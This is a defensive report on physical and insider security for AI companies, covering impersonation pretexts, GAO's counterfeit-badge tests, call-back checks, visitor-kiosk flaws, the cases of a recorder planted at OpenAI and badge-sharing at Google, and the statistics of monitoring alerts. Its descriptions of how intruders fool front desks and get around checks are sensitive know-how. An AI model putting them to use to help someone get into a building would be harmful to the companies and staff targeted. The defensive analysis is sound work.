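| The colleague who forgot a badge | Anyone who knows the building and its people works there | The desk finds the staff record and photograph, and a manager confirms |

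Another example from RAND is a person who claims to have just been inside and left something behind. This implies that somebody else has already checked them.

Inspectors are the most awkward case because some are allowed to enter without an appointment. But a genuine inspector can usually wait a few minutes while reception staff call the inspector's office, and can then accept an escort.

Building work gives a stranger an excuse to carry tools and spend hours in a sensitive room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2004 operation in which Australian intelligence agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in Dili, East Timor. The agents planted listening devices in the cabinet room during negotiations over an oil treaty.

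### The Sumitomo Mitsui case

The attempted theft from Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, the most famous supposed example of attackers posing as cleaners, was probably an inside job. Marc Kirby, the detective who led the investigation, described it that way in The Register's *How police busted UK's biggest cybercrime case* (2009), published after the trial. RAND attributes the attempt to attackers posing as night janitors, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat this.

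In September 2004, two men came to the bank's reception desk in the early evening, and one asked for the security supervisor, Kevin O'Donoghue. The man had a foreign accent, but the receptionist did not find this unusual at an international bank, according to Ando's BBC report, *The big heist that came so close*. O'Donoghue led the men upstairs. They used a memory stick to install commercial software that recorded keystrokes, and came back days later to collect employees' usernames and passwords. In October, they tried to transfer £229 million to accounts abroad, but failed because they filled in part of the transfer form incorrectly.

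When other employees challenged the visitors, O'Donoghue told them that the men were only there for a card game. Ando reports that colleagues had also begun to wonder why O'Donoghue was asking about extra access badges. O'Donoghue had tampered with the cameras, but some surviving footage showed him with the two men.

Checking the bank's cleaners more carefully, as the janitor version suggests, would have made no difference. These visitors had a host who expected them and stayed with them, so they would have satisfied an ordinary visitor policy. The bank needed a check that O'Donoghue didn't control, such as a second person's approval for evening visits to the trading floor. Colleagues also needed someone outside the security team to whom they could report odd explanations, such as a card game.

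### Counterfeit credentials in US government tests

Some of the best evidence on document checks comes from the US General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, now called the Government Accountability Office. *Security Breaches at Federal Agencies and Airports* (Hast, 2000) describes how GAO undercover agents visited 19 federal sites, including the Pentagon and the headquarters of the CIA and the FBI, and two commercial airports in April and May 2000. The agents said they were armed police officers and in most cases showed false badges and identity cards.

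| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Sites the agents entered | 21 of 21 |
| Sites entered at the first attempt | 18 of 21 |
| Sites that needed a second visit | 3 of 21 |
| Times anyone challenged the credentials | 0 |
| Sites where agents reached the door of a cabinet secretary's or agency head's suite | 15 of 16 |
| Suites entered, where agents tried | 5 of 5 |

The agents succeeded on 21 of 24 visits without good forgeries. One badge was a film prop. The identity cards, which they made with ordinary office equipment, didn't look like any genuine police credential, but a guard who had never seen a real one had nothing to compare them with.

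Some guards didn't check everyone's identification. At one site, three agents arrived by car and only the driver showed identification, but all three received visitor passes marked "No Escort Required". At another site, agents told a receptionist that they were old colleagues of the department head, who was out, and got a tour of the head's suite.

A second check of the same document added little. At one airport, a guard and the agents waited about ten minutes for a police officer, who examined the agents' credentials and then walked them around the metal detector. Calling the police force they claimed to work for would have been far more useful.

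These results probably overstate how easily an ordinary visitor could get in. Guards are likely to defer to armed police, and GAO chose the sites for their importance or symbolic value rather than at random. The tests also took place before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The agencies later changed their policies, according to GAO's *Counterfeit Identification and Identification Fraud Raise Security Concerns* (2003).

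Yet GAO had similar success in Atlanta in February and March 2002, after the attacks. Its investigators used counterfeit police credentials to obtain genuine passes for federal office buildings, then copied them. One agent got into a building using identification with someone else's photograph on it. GAO found that the employee who issued the passes had not followed the procedure for verifying identity. That lapse undermined later checks, because other guards had good reason to trust a pass from their own building. One guard gave an investigator an after-hours entry code.

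GAO's tests of driving licence offices show why staff need to report suspect documents as well as notice them. Investigators used counterfeit documents to obtain genuine licences in seven states and the District of Columbia. One employee questioned the paper of a birth certificate and another saw that a birth date didn't match official records, but both gave the documents back. At least one state required staff to confiscate suspect documents and alert its other offices, but they didn't do so. A company's receptionist shouldn't seize anyone's passport, but can report the attempt to security staff and the company's other sites, since the visitor could otherwise try another entrance.

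GAO also warned about "negative" checks, which search a database for damaging information about a name. An invented person has no such record and passes. Visitor systems that compare names with a list of banned people have the same weakness. They can identify a banned person who gives their real name, but a clean result doesn't confirm anyone's identity.

### A sound visitor process

A good process gives desk staff information that the visitor didn't supply. It has six steps, and leaving out any of them can help an intruder.

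1. **The host registers the visit beforehand**, with the visitor's name, employer, purpose, time and destination. Without this, the desk starts from the visitor's story, and knowing an employee's name may be enough to sound expected.
2. **The desk checks an identity document** against the visitor's face and the registration. Otherwise, anyone who learns of an appointment can arrive in place of the real visitor.
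3. **The desk confirms the visit with the host or employer**, using contact details it already holds. If it uses a number from the visitor, an accomplice can answer.
4. **The desk issues a visibly different badge that expires.** If visitors' badges look like employees' badges, staff can't tell who should have an escort. If they don't expire, a visitor can return the next day without another check.
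5. **An escort stays with the visitor throughout.** Without one, a person whom the desk approved for a single meeting can wander into other rooms.
6. **The desk records the departure and recovers the badge.** If it doesn't, nobody knows whether the visitor is still in the building, and the badge may help someone else to get in.

The third step, known as a call-back, is the most important defence against a pretext. For a meeting, the host can simply come to the lobby and recognise the guest. For a contractor, the desk should take the number from the supply contract or the company's own directory, because a number on a work order, business card or recent email may come from whoever invented the story. The desk should also ask the employer whom it sent, rather than offer a name that a busy dispatcher might just agree with.

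An incoming call does not confirm who a visitor is. If someone phones to say that a technician is on the way, reception staff learn only that the caller knows about the visit. They should end the call and ring the technician's employer themselves.

An escort has to do more than walk beside the visitor. Three of GAO's 21 sites required escorts, and at all three an agent took an unsearched case into a toilet without the escort. At one, the agents left their escort and walked around the building unchallenged for about 15 minutes, which is long enough to do harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries in which testers obtained sensitive information just by looking around in 91 percent of attempts. They needed less than 15 minutes in 49 percent.

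Escorts need few enough visitors to watch all of them, and a colleague who can take over if they have to leave. In a data hall, they also need to understand the work, because a receptionist can watch a technician work on a server for an hour without knowing whether the technician is repairing it or adding something.

Visitors need escorts even when staff know them, because recognising someone confirms only who they are. Truyo's *PE.L1-3.10.3*, a page of guidance on a US security requirement, describes an employee who finds a co-worker's friend walking alone near the offices. The employee knows and trusts the friend but still stops to ask why they are there.

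### An unannounced maintenance visit

Suppose a technician arrives at an AI company's data centre at 4.40 on a Friday afternoon. They wear the uniform of the firm that services the cooling system and show a photo card and a work order. They say a remote alarm has detected a failing pump, and the servers will overheat if nobody repairs it before the weekend.

The guard finds no registration for the visit, so the technician can't go in unless someone else confirms the story. The guard asks for a driving licence, and the name on it matches the one on the photo card. The match makes it more likely that the visitor is using their real name, but doesn't show that the cooling firm sent them.

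The guard then calls the site's facilities engineer, who checks the cooling system's readings and finds no fault. The readings come from the company's own equipment and are strong evidence against the story, but they aren't conclusive because a sensor could have failed.

Next, the guard rings the cooling firm on the number in its contract. The evening operator can't find the job but says the day team sometimes enters jobs late. The technician offers a supervisor's mobile number, which the guard declines to use.

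The guard refuses entry and offers to arrange a visit once the firm confirms the job. The technician waits outside the controlled area or leaves. The guard records the name, time, vehicle and reason for refusal, and tells the security manager, the cooling firm and the company's other sites.

The guard can turn the technician away without deciding whether they are lying. A scheduling mistake may be the most likely explanation. If so, an honest person has made a wasted trip and the company may have to pay a call-out fee, but both are minor compared with letting an unknown person work beside the servers.

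A real emergency would change the outcome because the company could confirm it independently. If the facilities engineer saw the temperature rising and the cooling firm named the technician it had sent, a duty manager could approve the visit. The engineer would then escort the technician only to that pump. If the firm didn't answer, the site could use its own staff or a contractor it had already approved. The site needs to arrange this in advance, because a guard with no safe way to handle an emergency will find it very hard to turn away someone who claims there is one.

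### What the NIST controls require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, catalogues safeguards for US government systems, and many private companies also use it. Three of its physical controls cover most of the visitor process. Their current wording is in *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)*, published by FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies.

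| Control | In plain words |
|---|---|
| PE-2, authorisations | Keep an approved list of people who may enter, give them credentials, review the list and remove anyone who no longer needs access |
| PE-3, access control | Check authorisation before letting anyone in, control entrances and exits, keep logs, escort visitors, and protect keys and change them when necessary |
| PE-8, visitor records | Keep records of visits for a set period, review them and report anything unusual |

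Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PE-8 Visitor Access Records* lists the details a visitor record may contain: the visitor's name, organisation and signature, the identification they showed, the date, their arrival and departure times, the purpose of the visit and the person they visited. A reviewer could use these details to notice that a technician comes only when a particular employee is on duty, or that someone arrived and never left.

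The controls leave important decisions to each organisation, including how often to review the records and when to escort visitors. One data centre could escort every visitor and another only those entering the data hall, and both could meet PE-3. None of the three controls specifies a call-back, so a company has to add that itself.

An optional addition to PE-2 requires visitors to show two forms of identification. It isn't in any of FedRAMP's baselines, the sets of controls that cloud providers must meet. It would have done little to stop GAO's agents, who usually showed two false items. A second document helps only if it is harder to forge than the first or someone can verify it with the issuer.

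### Cloned voices, false documents and false applicants

Software can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were sending AI-generated voice messages that impersonated senior US officials. Recognising the chief executive's voice on the phone therefore gives a receptionist little reason to trust the caller.

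A call-back should withstand a cloned voice because it depends on which phone is reached, and the front desk chooses the number. This conclusion is based on how the check works rather than on measured results at front desks, and there are several ways to get around a call-back.

An attacker may take over the phone number that staff call to verify someone. In SIM swapping, a criminal gets a phone company to transfer a victim's mobile number to another phone. RAND cites a ring that stole $400 million in cryptocurrency from 50 people this way. Calling a switchboard or meeting the person in the lobby is safer than calling a mobile number. An attacker who can edit the supplier directory can also replace the number there, so changes to the directory need a separate check.

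A technician's employer may itself be a front company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how well-resourced intelligence services set up such companies to pose as suppliers or contractors. If the reception desk calls one, the company will truthfully confirm that it sent the technician. The desk can't detect this, so the buyer has to investigate the supplier before signing a contract.

AI-generated identity documents are a bigger threat to online registration than to the front desk, because a convincing image of a passport may be enough to register online. A visitor at the desk needs a physical ID, which GAO's agents could already fake in 2000. Equipment that verifies the digitally signed data in a passport's chip is a better defence than asking receptionists to inspect documents more closely, although it establishes only identity.

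In June 2025, the US Justice Department announced that North Korean IT workers had used stolen and fake identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies. Accomplices kept some of the company laptops in American homes so that the workers appeared to be in the country. Meeting candidates in person and checking their documents makes this kind of fraud harder.

A job interview also brings a stranger into the office with a genuine appointment and a friendly host. RAND warns that capable attackers may train someone to be a strong candidate. That person could learn a lot from a tour even if they didn't get the job. An AI company can reduce this risk by interviewing candidates in rooms beside the lobby and saving the tour of the research floor for those it hires.

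### Deliveries

A delivered object may stay in the building after the driver leaves. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal that contained a listening device. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the Americans didn't discover it until 1952. They also cite a 2015 report that US intelligence had intercepted network equipment on its way to Syria, added malware and sent it on. When equipment is intercepted like this, the driver, the paperwork and the supplier can all be genuine.

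NIST control PE-16 requires organisations to authorise and record the system components that enter and leave a site. Staff can match each delivery to an order, compare serial numbers with the supplier's list and look for signs of tampering. The driver can stay at the loading bay while employees take the goods inside. Staff should keep unexpected gifts out of meeting rooms.

Collections need the same care, because a courier who says they have come for a faulty drive may leave with data. Whoever releases the drive should have an approved removal request from inside the company. These checks make it harder to deliver an extra device or remove a drive under a pretext, but they won't reveal a well-hidden change to a chip.

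### Building sites beside live halls

Visitor checks are hardest to apply on a large building site. An AI data centre may open in phases, with one hall running customers' work while builders finish the next. Some sites have 5,000 to 7,000 workers from all over the country, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Data Center Hyper Growth Is Outpacing Security Execution, ISC West Panel Says* (2026). The panellists mostly worked for companies that sell or install security equipment, so their remarks reflect professional experience rather than measurements.

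No host can recognise thousands of people, and many work for a subcontractor of a subcontractor. One panellist, Glenn Lemke, pointed to badges that remain in the system after their holders have finished work. A simple example shows how quickly these can accumulate. Suppose a site has 6,000 workers and 5 percent of them finish each week. That is 300 people. If the site cancels unused badges only every 13 weeks, then just before each review it could have

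300 × 13 = 3,900 active badges

belonging to people who no longer work there. If badges expired after a week unless the employer renewed them, there would be about 300.

A company can also keep builders apart from the people on the live side, with a solid wall, separate entrances and construction badges that don't open any door to the live side. It then treats a builder who needs to cross over as a visitor, which means registering them, calling their employer and escorting them. This takes time, but far fewer people need to cross than work on the site.

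The day a new hall opens is another weak point, because people who could enter freely the day before should lose access. The company needs to cancel their permissions, change any keys, search the hall for equipment that shouldn't be there, and test the doors. Lemke also warned that a technician who makes an installation mistake once may repeat it 60 or 70 times.

### Flaws in visitor-management software

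Many lobbies now have a tablet or kiosk where visitors check themselves in. It can notify the host, print a badge and keep the visitor record, but it is also a computer with sensitive information in the part of the building that is easiest to reach.

Crowley (2019), of IBM's security testing team X-Force Red, reported that two summer interns found 19 previously unknown flaws in five popular visitor systems. Several products had default administrator passwords, which gave anyone who knew them complete control. Some flaws let a person at the kiosk leave the check-in screen and use the underlying Windows computer. Depending on how a company had set up the system, an attacker could then issue a valid badge or reach the internal network.

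Security Today's *IBM Finds Security Flaws in Visitor Check-In Systems* (2019) notes that an attacker could use the list of expected visitors to impersonate someone with an appointment. This defeats advance registration, because the intruder knows which name to give, when to arrive and whom to ask for. The main remaining obstacles are the document check and the host in the lobby. Many kiosks are meant to work without an attendant, so there may be nobody to compare the visitor with the document.

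The makers of several of the five products had issued or planned fixes by the time IBM published its findings, and the interns didn't test cloud-based visitor tools. The research is therefore poor evidence of how secure today's leading products are. CVEFeed's *Company Visitor Management System* lists more recent flaws, several from May 2025 rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity and another from April 2026, but all of them are in one package from a website that distributes programming projects.

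Crowley recommends installing updates, changing default passwords, encrypting the kiosk's disk and removing any network connection or administrator rights it doesn't need. A company can also delete old visitor records and show only the current day's appointments at the desk. An employee should have to approve any badge that opens doors before the kiosk can issue it.

### Delay, discourtesy and uneven suspicion

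The front desk spends less time checking visitors when employees register them before they arrive. If an office has 80 visitors a day and the desk spends five minutes confirming each one by phone, the calls take 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours. If hosts register 70 of the visitors in advance and collect them from the lobby, the desk has ten calls to make, which take 50 minutes.

The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) calls for "proportionate security friction", meaning no more inconvenience than the risk requires. If two measures give equal protection at equal cost, the company should choose the one that disrupts work less. On this principle, a guest who stays in a meeting room beside the lobby needs fewer checks than a technician who will open a server.

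Some visitors will feel insulted by an identity check, particularly if they have come many times before. It helps to tell them in the invitation what to bring and how long check-in takes. It helps even more if investors and senior executives' friends go through the same process, because a receptionist who is used to making exceptions for important people will find it hard to refuse an impostor who acts like one.

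Leaving checks to instinct is worse, because staff may be more suspicious of people whose accent, skin colour, clothes or disability makes them seem unfamiliar. That is unfair to innocent visitors, and it doesn't find many intruders. Suppose one visitor in 10,000 is an intruder, and guards stop 500 of every 10,000 visitors because of their appearance. Even if the guards had a 50 percent chance of stopping an intruder, only about one in 1,000 of the people they stopped would be one. An intruder who looks like they belong may also get in without being questioned, as GAO's agents did when they posed as police officers.

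The identity check and call-back should therefore depend on the visitor's destination and purpose, not on how they look. Guards still need some discretion to respond to behaviour, such as leaving an escort or trying a locked door. If guards write down the reason for every extra check and refusal, a manager can see whether they are stopping some groups more often than others.

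## Employees and contractors with valid badges

Even perfect entrance checks will admit an employee who has decided to steal, because the badge is genuine and the face matches the photograph on file. Controls inside the building can still limit what that person does. They include restricting which rooms the badge opens and at what hours, requiring other people to be present, restricting what the employee may carry, and reviewing the access records afterwards.

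Insiders, including contractors, can learn where the cameras are, wait for a quiet evening and try again the next week if something goes wrong. A cleaner may see more of an office than most researchers do. But unlike strangers, insiders have given the company their names, so the company can use its records to identify them.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized audio recorder in an executive conference room at one of its San Francisco offices. Someone had folded it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of the television, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October, federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing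 Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says he was charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications.

The criminal complaint alleges that Alfozan first looked for a suitable room by using an internal productivity tool to search for OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, executives' locations and meetings with outside partners, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account associated with his spouse to ask about making and hiding a recorder. Investigators link the account to him because it shared identifiers with his own. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports that some of the questions included technical details of the device that OpenAI found.

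Investigators believe the employee planted the recorder around 28 September. According to KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), he was not authorised to enter the room, which had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the office recorded him near it about six times that month. His presence near the room is weak evidence on its own, since employees walk past conference rooms all day.

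OpenAI then added a camera, which allegedly filmed Alfozan entering the room and checking behind the television on 5 October. This is much stronger evidence, because someone who knew nothing about the recorder would have little reason to look there. Later that day, security staff found a second, similar recorder with his wallet and identification in a bag he had left unattended elsewhere in the building.

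OpenAI said it used its own models to understand the device and trace it to an employee, whom it dismissed. It also said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover conversations in the room, where people discussed sensitive research, future products and dealings with government agencies.

### Where the prosecution stands

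A grand jury indicted Alfozan on 27 October on a charge of intercepting at least one conversation between about 28 September and 5 October, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. He has pleaded not guilty to the single charge, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). The trial is set for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*), though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

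Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. In October, they told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project. They suggested he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. A month later, they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent.

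Prosecutors then changed their position on trade secrets. At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse still ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. One of Alfozan's lawyers predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory".

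The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December.

*El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the dozens of recorded OpenAI conversations date from September. The recorder behind the television had been there for only about two days when staff found it. If both claims are right, many of the recordings probably came from another device or another room, and OpenAI's search interrupted recording that was already under way.

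### Room permissions and time limits

A controller can hold a separate list of permitted badges for each door. If 12 people in a company of 1,500 need a room, the other 1,488 badges should not open it. But a policy restricting the room isn't enough. If the door has no reader, or people prop it open between meetings, anyone on the floor can walk in. OpenAI may have left its conference room easy to enter after 30 September to see who came back, but somebody had already managed to plant a recorder there.

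Permissions also accumulate. An engineer who moves between three projects in two years may still be able to enter all three project rooms, because people tend to report missing permissions but not extra ones. Sites can limit this by having each permission expire after, say, three months unless the person responsible for the room renews it.

Time limits work best for people with regular hours. A cleaner's badge can work only from six to nine on weekday evenings, and a contractor's badge can expire on the day the contract ends. Researchers are harder to restrict because many work late before a deadline. A company could let them onto the main floor at any hour and limit the hours only for the most sensitive rooms.

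### Prompt revocation

When someone leaves, the company needs to cancel their badge, phone credential and computer accounts at the same time. A dismissed employee can use a badge that still works to reach a colleague's unlocked laptop, or an account that still works to copy files from home. If the company is dismissing someone it suspects, it should cancel all their access during the dismissal meeting.

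A contractor's departure is easier to miss than an employee's, because the human resources department usually has no record of contractors and only their own employer knows that they have left. The contract should require that employer to report departures the same day.

A cancelled badge may also keep working at some doors. A local controller that loses its link to the central server can go on admitting people using its last copy of the valid-badge list. After an urgent cancellation, someone should confirm that every controller has received the change.

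Revoking a person's access does nothing about a device they have already planted. If there is reason to suspect someone, staff should also search the rooms that person used.

### Two-person integrity

Two-person integrity is a rule that nobody may be alone in a sensitive area, so an insider without an accomplice has to act in front of a witness. The door unlocks only when two authorised people present their badges within a few seconds of each other, and an alarm sounds if one badges out and leaves the other inside.

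The witness has to be able to see the work and understand it. A technician at the far end of the row looking at a phone offers little protection.

Two insiders who cooperate can defeat the rule, but the company can make it hard for them to work together. Suppose 30 technicians may enter a data hall and two of them are colluding. There are

30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 possible pairs.

Two technicians who choose their own partners can work together every day, but if the company picks one pair at random each day, the same two will work together about once every 14 months.

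The rule doubles the labour for every visit. If technicians make 40 half-hour visits a day, 20 hours of work become 40. A company will probably want to reserve it for the racks and key stores where a single person could do the most damage. It suits offices badly, because a researcher would have to leave the room whenever the only other person there went to lunch.

### Device bans and sweeps

A device ban keeps phones, watches, laptops and recorders out of a room, usually with lockers outside the door. It is easier to enforce than a ban on recording, because nobody has to work out what a phone is doing. Without searches, though, it relies on people's honesty, so it will stop someone who records meetings for convenience but not someone who hides a small recorder in a pocket.

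Bag searches and metal detectors are practical at a data hall that a few dozen people enter each day, but much less so at an office with 1,500 employees. The security team should approve medical devices such as hearing aids and insulin pumps in advance, so that nobody has to explain a medical condition to a guard while queuing.

A sweep is a search of a room for hidden devices. Searchers can use equipment that detects radio signals, but a recorder that only stores sound may not send any, so they also have to look in places such as behind the television. A room with little furniture and no spare equipment is quicker to search and has fewer places where a device could draw power.

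How often to sweep depends on how long the company can tolerate a recorder being in place. Suppose sweeps are *T* days apart, a recorder appears at a random time between two of them, and each sweep finds it with probability *d*. The average wait until the first sweep is *T* ÷ 2. Each miss adds another *T* days, and the average number of misses is 1/*d* − 1. The recorder therefore stays in place for an average of

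*T* × (1/*d* − 1/2) days.

| Time between sweeps | Every sweep finds it | Half of sweeps find it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 days | 1.5 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 45 days |

A careful weekly sweep leaves the recorder in place for a third as long as a careless one. The formula applies to an insider who doesn't know the schedule. Someone who does can remove the recorder the evening before a sweep and put it back the next day, so the dates should not be in a calendar that all employees can search.

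### A colleague with two badges

The case against Linwei Ding shows how an entry log can look normal when an employee is absent. Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and he had access to confidential information about its supercomputing data centres. According to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*, the 2024 indictment alleged that he had uploaded hundreds of files to a personal account while secretly working with two companies in China. Another employee allegedly scanned Ding's badge at his usual building on some days when he was in China, to make it look as if he were at work.

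Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of one of the companies. Google staff then reviewed surveillance footage and saw the colleague using Ding's badge. Apparently nobody had a reason to check the footage while the deception was going on.

A federal jury in San Francisco later convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. None of the counts was for the badge scans, so the account of the scans rests on the indictment.

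Anti-passback would not have helped if the colleague had also scanned the badge on the way out, but a fingerprint or face check would have. If Ding logged in from China on a day when his badge opened a door at his office, a simple rule comparing login and badge records could also have alerted Google. Two badges that are always scanned at the same reader seconds apart are a weaker clue, because some colleagues commute together.

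Any of these checks would have revealed that Ding was not at work, but Google needed to notice the uploads to catch the theft itself.

### What entry logs can reveal

Most useful checks of an entry log look for a contradiction, either within the log or between the log and another record.

| Pattern | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One badge at two distant sites within a short time | A cloned or lent badge | The clock at one site is wrong |
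| An entry without an exit, or the reverse | Tailgating or a shared badge | A colleague held the door |
| A login at an office computer by someone with no badge entry that day | An intruder using an employee's account | The employee followed a colleague in |
| Repeated refusals at a restricted door | Someone trying to get in | A permission that expired too soon |
| A new room or an unusual hour | Someone looking for information or an empty office | A new project or a deadline |

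The first pattern, often called impossible travel, can be found by dividing the distance between two uses of a badge by the time between them. If somebody uses a badge at an office and then 90 minutes later at a data centre 2,400 kilometres away, they would have had to travel at 1,600 kilometres an hour, nearly twice the speed of an airliner. This means that either there are two copies of the badge or one of the records is wrong.

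Detecting the third pattern requires the company to combine its door records with its computer records, which often belong to different departments. This is worth the effort because it can reveal a person who never used a badge.

Visits to unusual rooms or at unusual hours are the least reliable signs, because they depend on what is normal for that person. A programme can learn each employee's habits and flag departures from them, but it will also flag someone who has changed teams or has a new baby. It will not flag an insider who always works late on the same floor.

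Someone outside the security department should review security staff's entries. At Sumitomo Mitsui, the insider was the security supervisor, who might otherwise have investigated an odd entry.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company has 3,000 badge holders and checks each person's movements once per working day, which makes 750,000 checks in a 250-day year. Assume that five of those checks involve real misuse, and that the software catches 90 percent of the misuse and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent records. These rates are generous, given how similar guilty and innocent behaviour look.

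The software will then produce

- 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 true alerts, and
- 749,995 × 0.01 ≈ 7,500 false ones.

Only about one alert in 1,670 is real. The general formula, where *b* is the share of records that involve misuse, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, is

chance that an alert is real = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When misuse is this rare, the false alarm rate *f* matters far more than the detection rate *d*. Raising *d* from 90 to 100 percent adds half a true alert a year, while cutting *f* to 0.1 percent removes 6,750 false ones. At that rate, still only about one alert in 170 is real. For half the alerts to be real, the software could flag no more than about six innocent records in a million.

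At a 1 percent false alarm rate, the security team receives 30 alerts every working day. If each takes ten minutes to check, the team spends five hours a day on alerts, nearly all of them about innocent people.

Requiring two independent signs of misuse before raising an alert greatly reduces false alerts. If each sign catches 90 percent of misuse and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent records, the two together produce about 75 false alerts and four true ones a year, so about one alert in 20 is real. In practice, the signs are rarely independent. For example, an engineer who stays late to help another team before a launch is in an unusual room at an unusual hour for the same innocent reason.

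A company can do better with fixed rules about a few places. If only 12 people may enter a room, any other badge that opens its door indicates a fault or a violation, and the company can tell that it deserves attention without a statistical model.

### The case against heavy monitoring

With 7,500 false alerts among 3,000 people, the average innocent employee would come under suspicion two or three times a year. If security staff questioned people after each alert, employees would soon feel that the company distrusted them, and might become less willing to report a colleague's odd behaviour. Those reports matter because colleagues can notice things that door logs don't record. At Sumitomo Mitsui, for example, colleagues wondered about the extra badges and the supposed card game.

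Entry logs can also reveal private matters, such as who often meets whom, who arrives late and who has started leaving early for medical appointments. Managers may be tempted to use the logs to check attendance, and employees have good reason to object if they do, because the system was introduced to catch spies.

The companies also compete for a small number of researchers, who can leave for a rival with fewer restrictions. Those who stay may work more slowly and come up with fewer ideas if they need permission to enter another team's room or worry that an unplanned conversation will look suspicious.

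Suspicion may also fall unevenly. Prosecutors in the OpenAI case cited Alfozan's one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia and his contacts there. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that his lawyers replied that he had travelled to and from the country 20 times in five years, was about to start parental leave and expected to become a US citizen soon. A court can weigh such explanations in an individual case, but a company that treated foreign relatives and trips home as warning signs would flag many of its immigrant engineers, almost all of them innocent.

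The best reply is that controls can be narrow and still useful. OpenAI found the recorder by searching a room, and got its strongest footage from one camera it added afterwards. Neither step required scoring every employee's daily movements. Permissions, device bans and two-person integrity apply to everyone who enters a particular room, so they don't single anybody out.

The company still needs general records. The alleged searches for meeting rooms could help investigators only because a system had already stored them, along with everybody else's searches. A reasonable compromise is to keep such records but let staff examine a named person's movements only for a specific reason and with a second person's approval. The company should tell employees what it keeps and rule out using the records to measure attendance.

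Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Deleting them after 90 days protects privacy, but it would have hampered an investigation of Ding. His uploads began in 2022, and Google learned of the Beijing appearance only in late December 2023, by which time the badge records from the first uploads would have been deleted. A company could keep logs for its most sensitive rooms for several years and front-door logs for a few months, but front-door logs can matter too, since the false entries in Ding's name were made at the door of an ordinary office building.

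## What standards and AI companies require

Few rules require a private AI company to use specific types of doors or badges, or to escort visitors. Companies choose their own measures, often using general security standards, audits and AI-specific proposals. Many of those proposals build on RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

### RAND's benchmarks

RAND gives a benchmark for each level, a set of measures that should roughly achieve it. Each benchmark includes everything from the levels below. The main physical measures are:

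| Level | Where the weights are | Offices, staff and testing |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Ordinary cloud data centres with guards | Screens that lock after about a minute |
| SL2 | Guards, entry only for authorised people, restricted and logged visits | Cameras, alarms and guards; company-owned badge readers for secure areas |
| SL3 | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space; hourly sweeps for intruders and monthly sweeps for devices | Tests in which hired specialists try to get in |
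| SL4 | People and electronic systems guarding every route; a record of every entry; no phones, laptops or USB sticks near the weights | Physical tests by specialists who have dealt with foreign intelligence services |
| SL5 | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works alone; weekly inspection of equipment | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

SL1 requires little more than keeping the weights mainly with an ordinary cloud provider. SL2 confines the weights to servers and extends protection to the company's offices. A company that uses a standard cloud provider automatically meets SL2's guarding requirement, so most of the additional physical security work is in its offices. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

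SL3 does cover them. It also requires two barriers on every path, so one propped door or deceived receptionist no longer exposes the machines. The sweeps limit how long an intruder or a planted device can stay, but some attacks are faster. An hourly sweep reaches an intruder after half an hour on average, while by one estimate the TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes.

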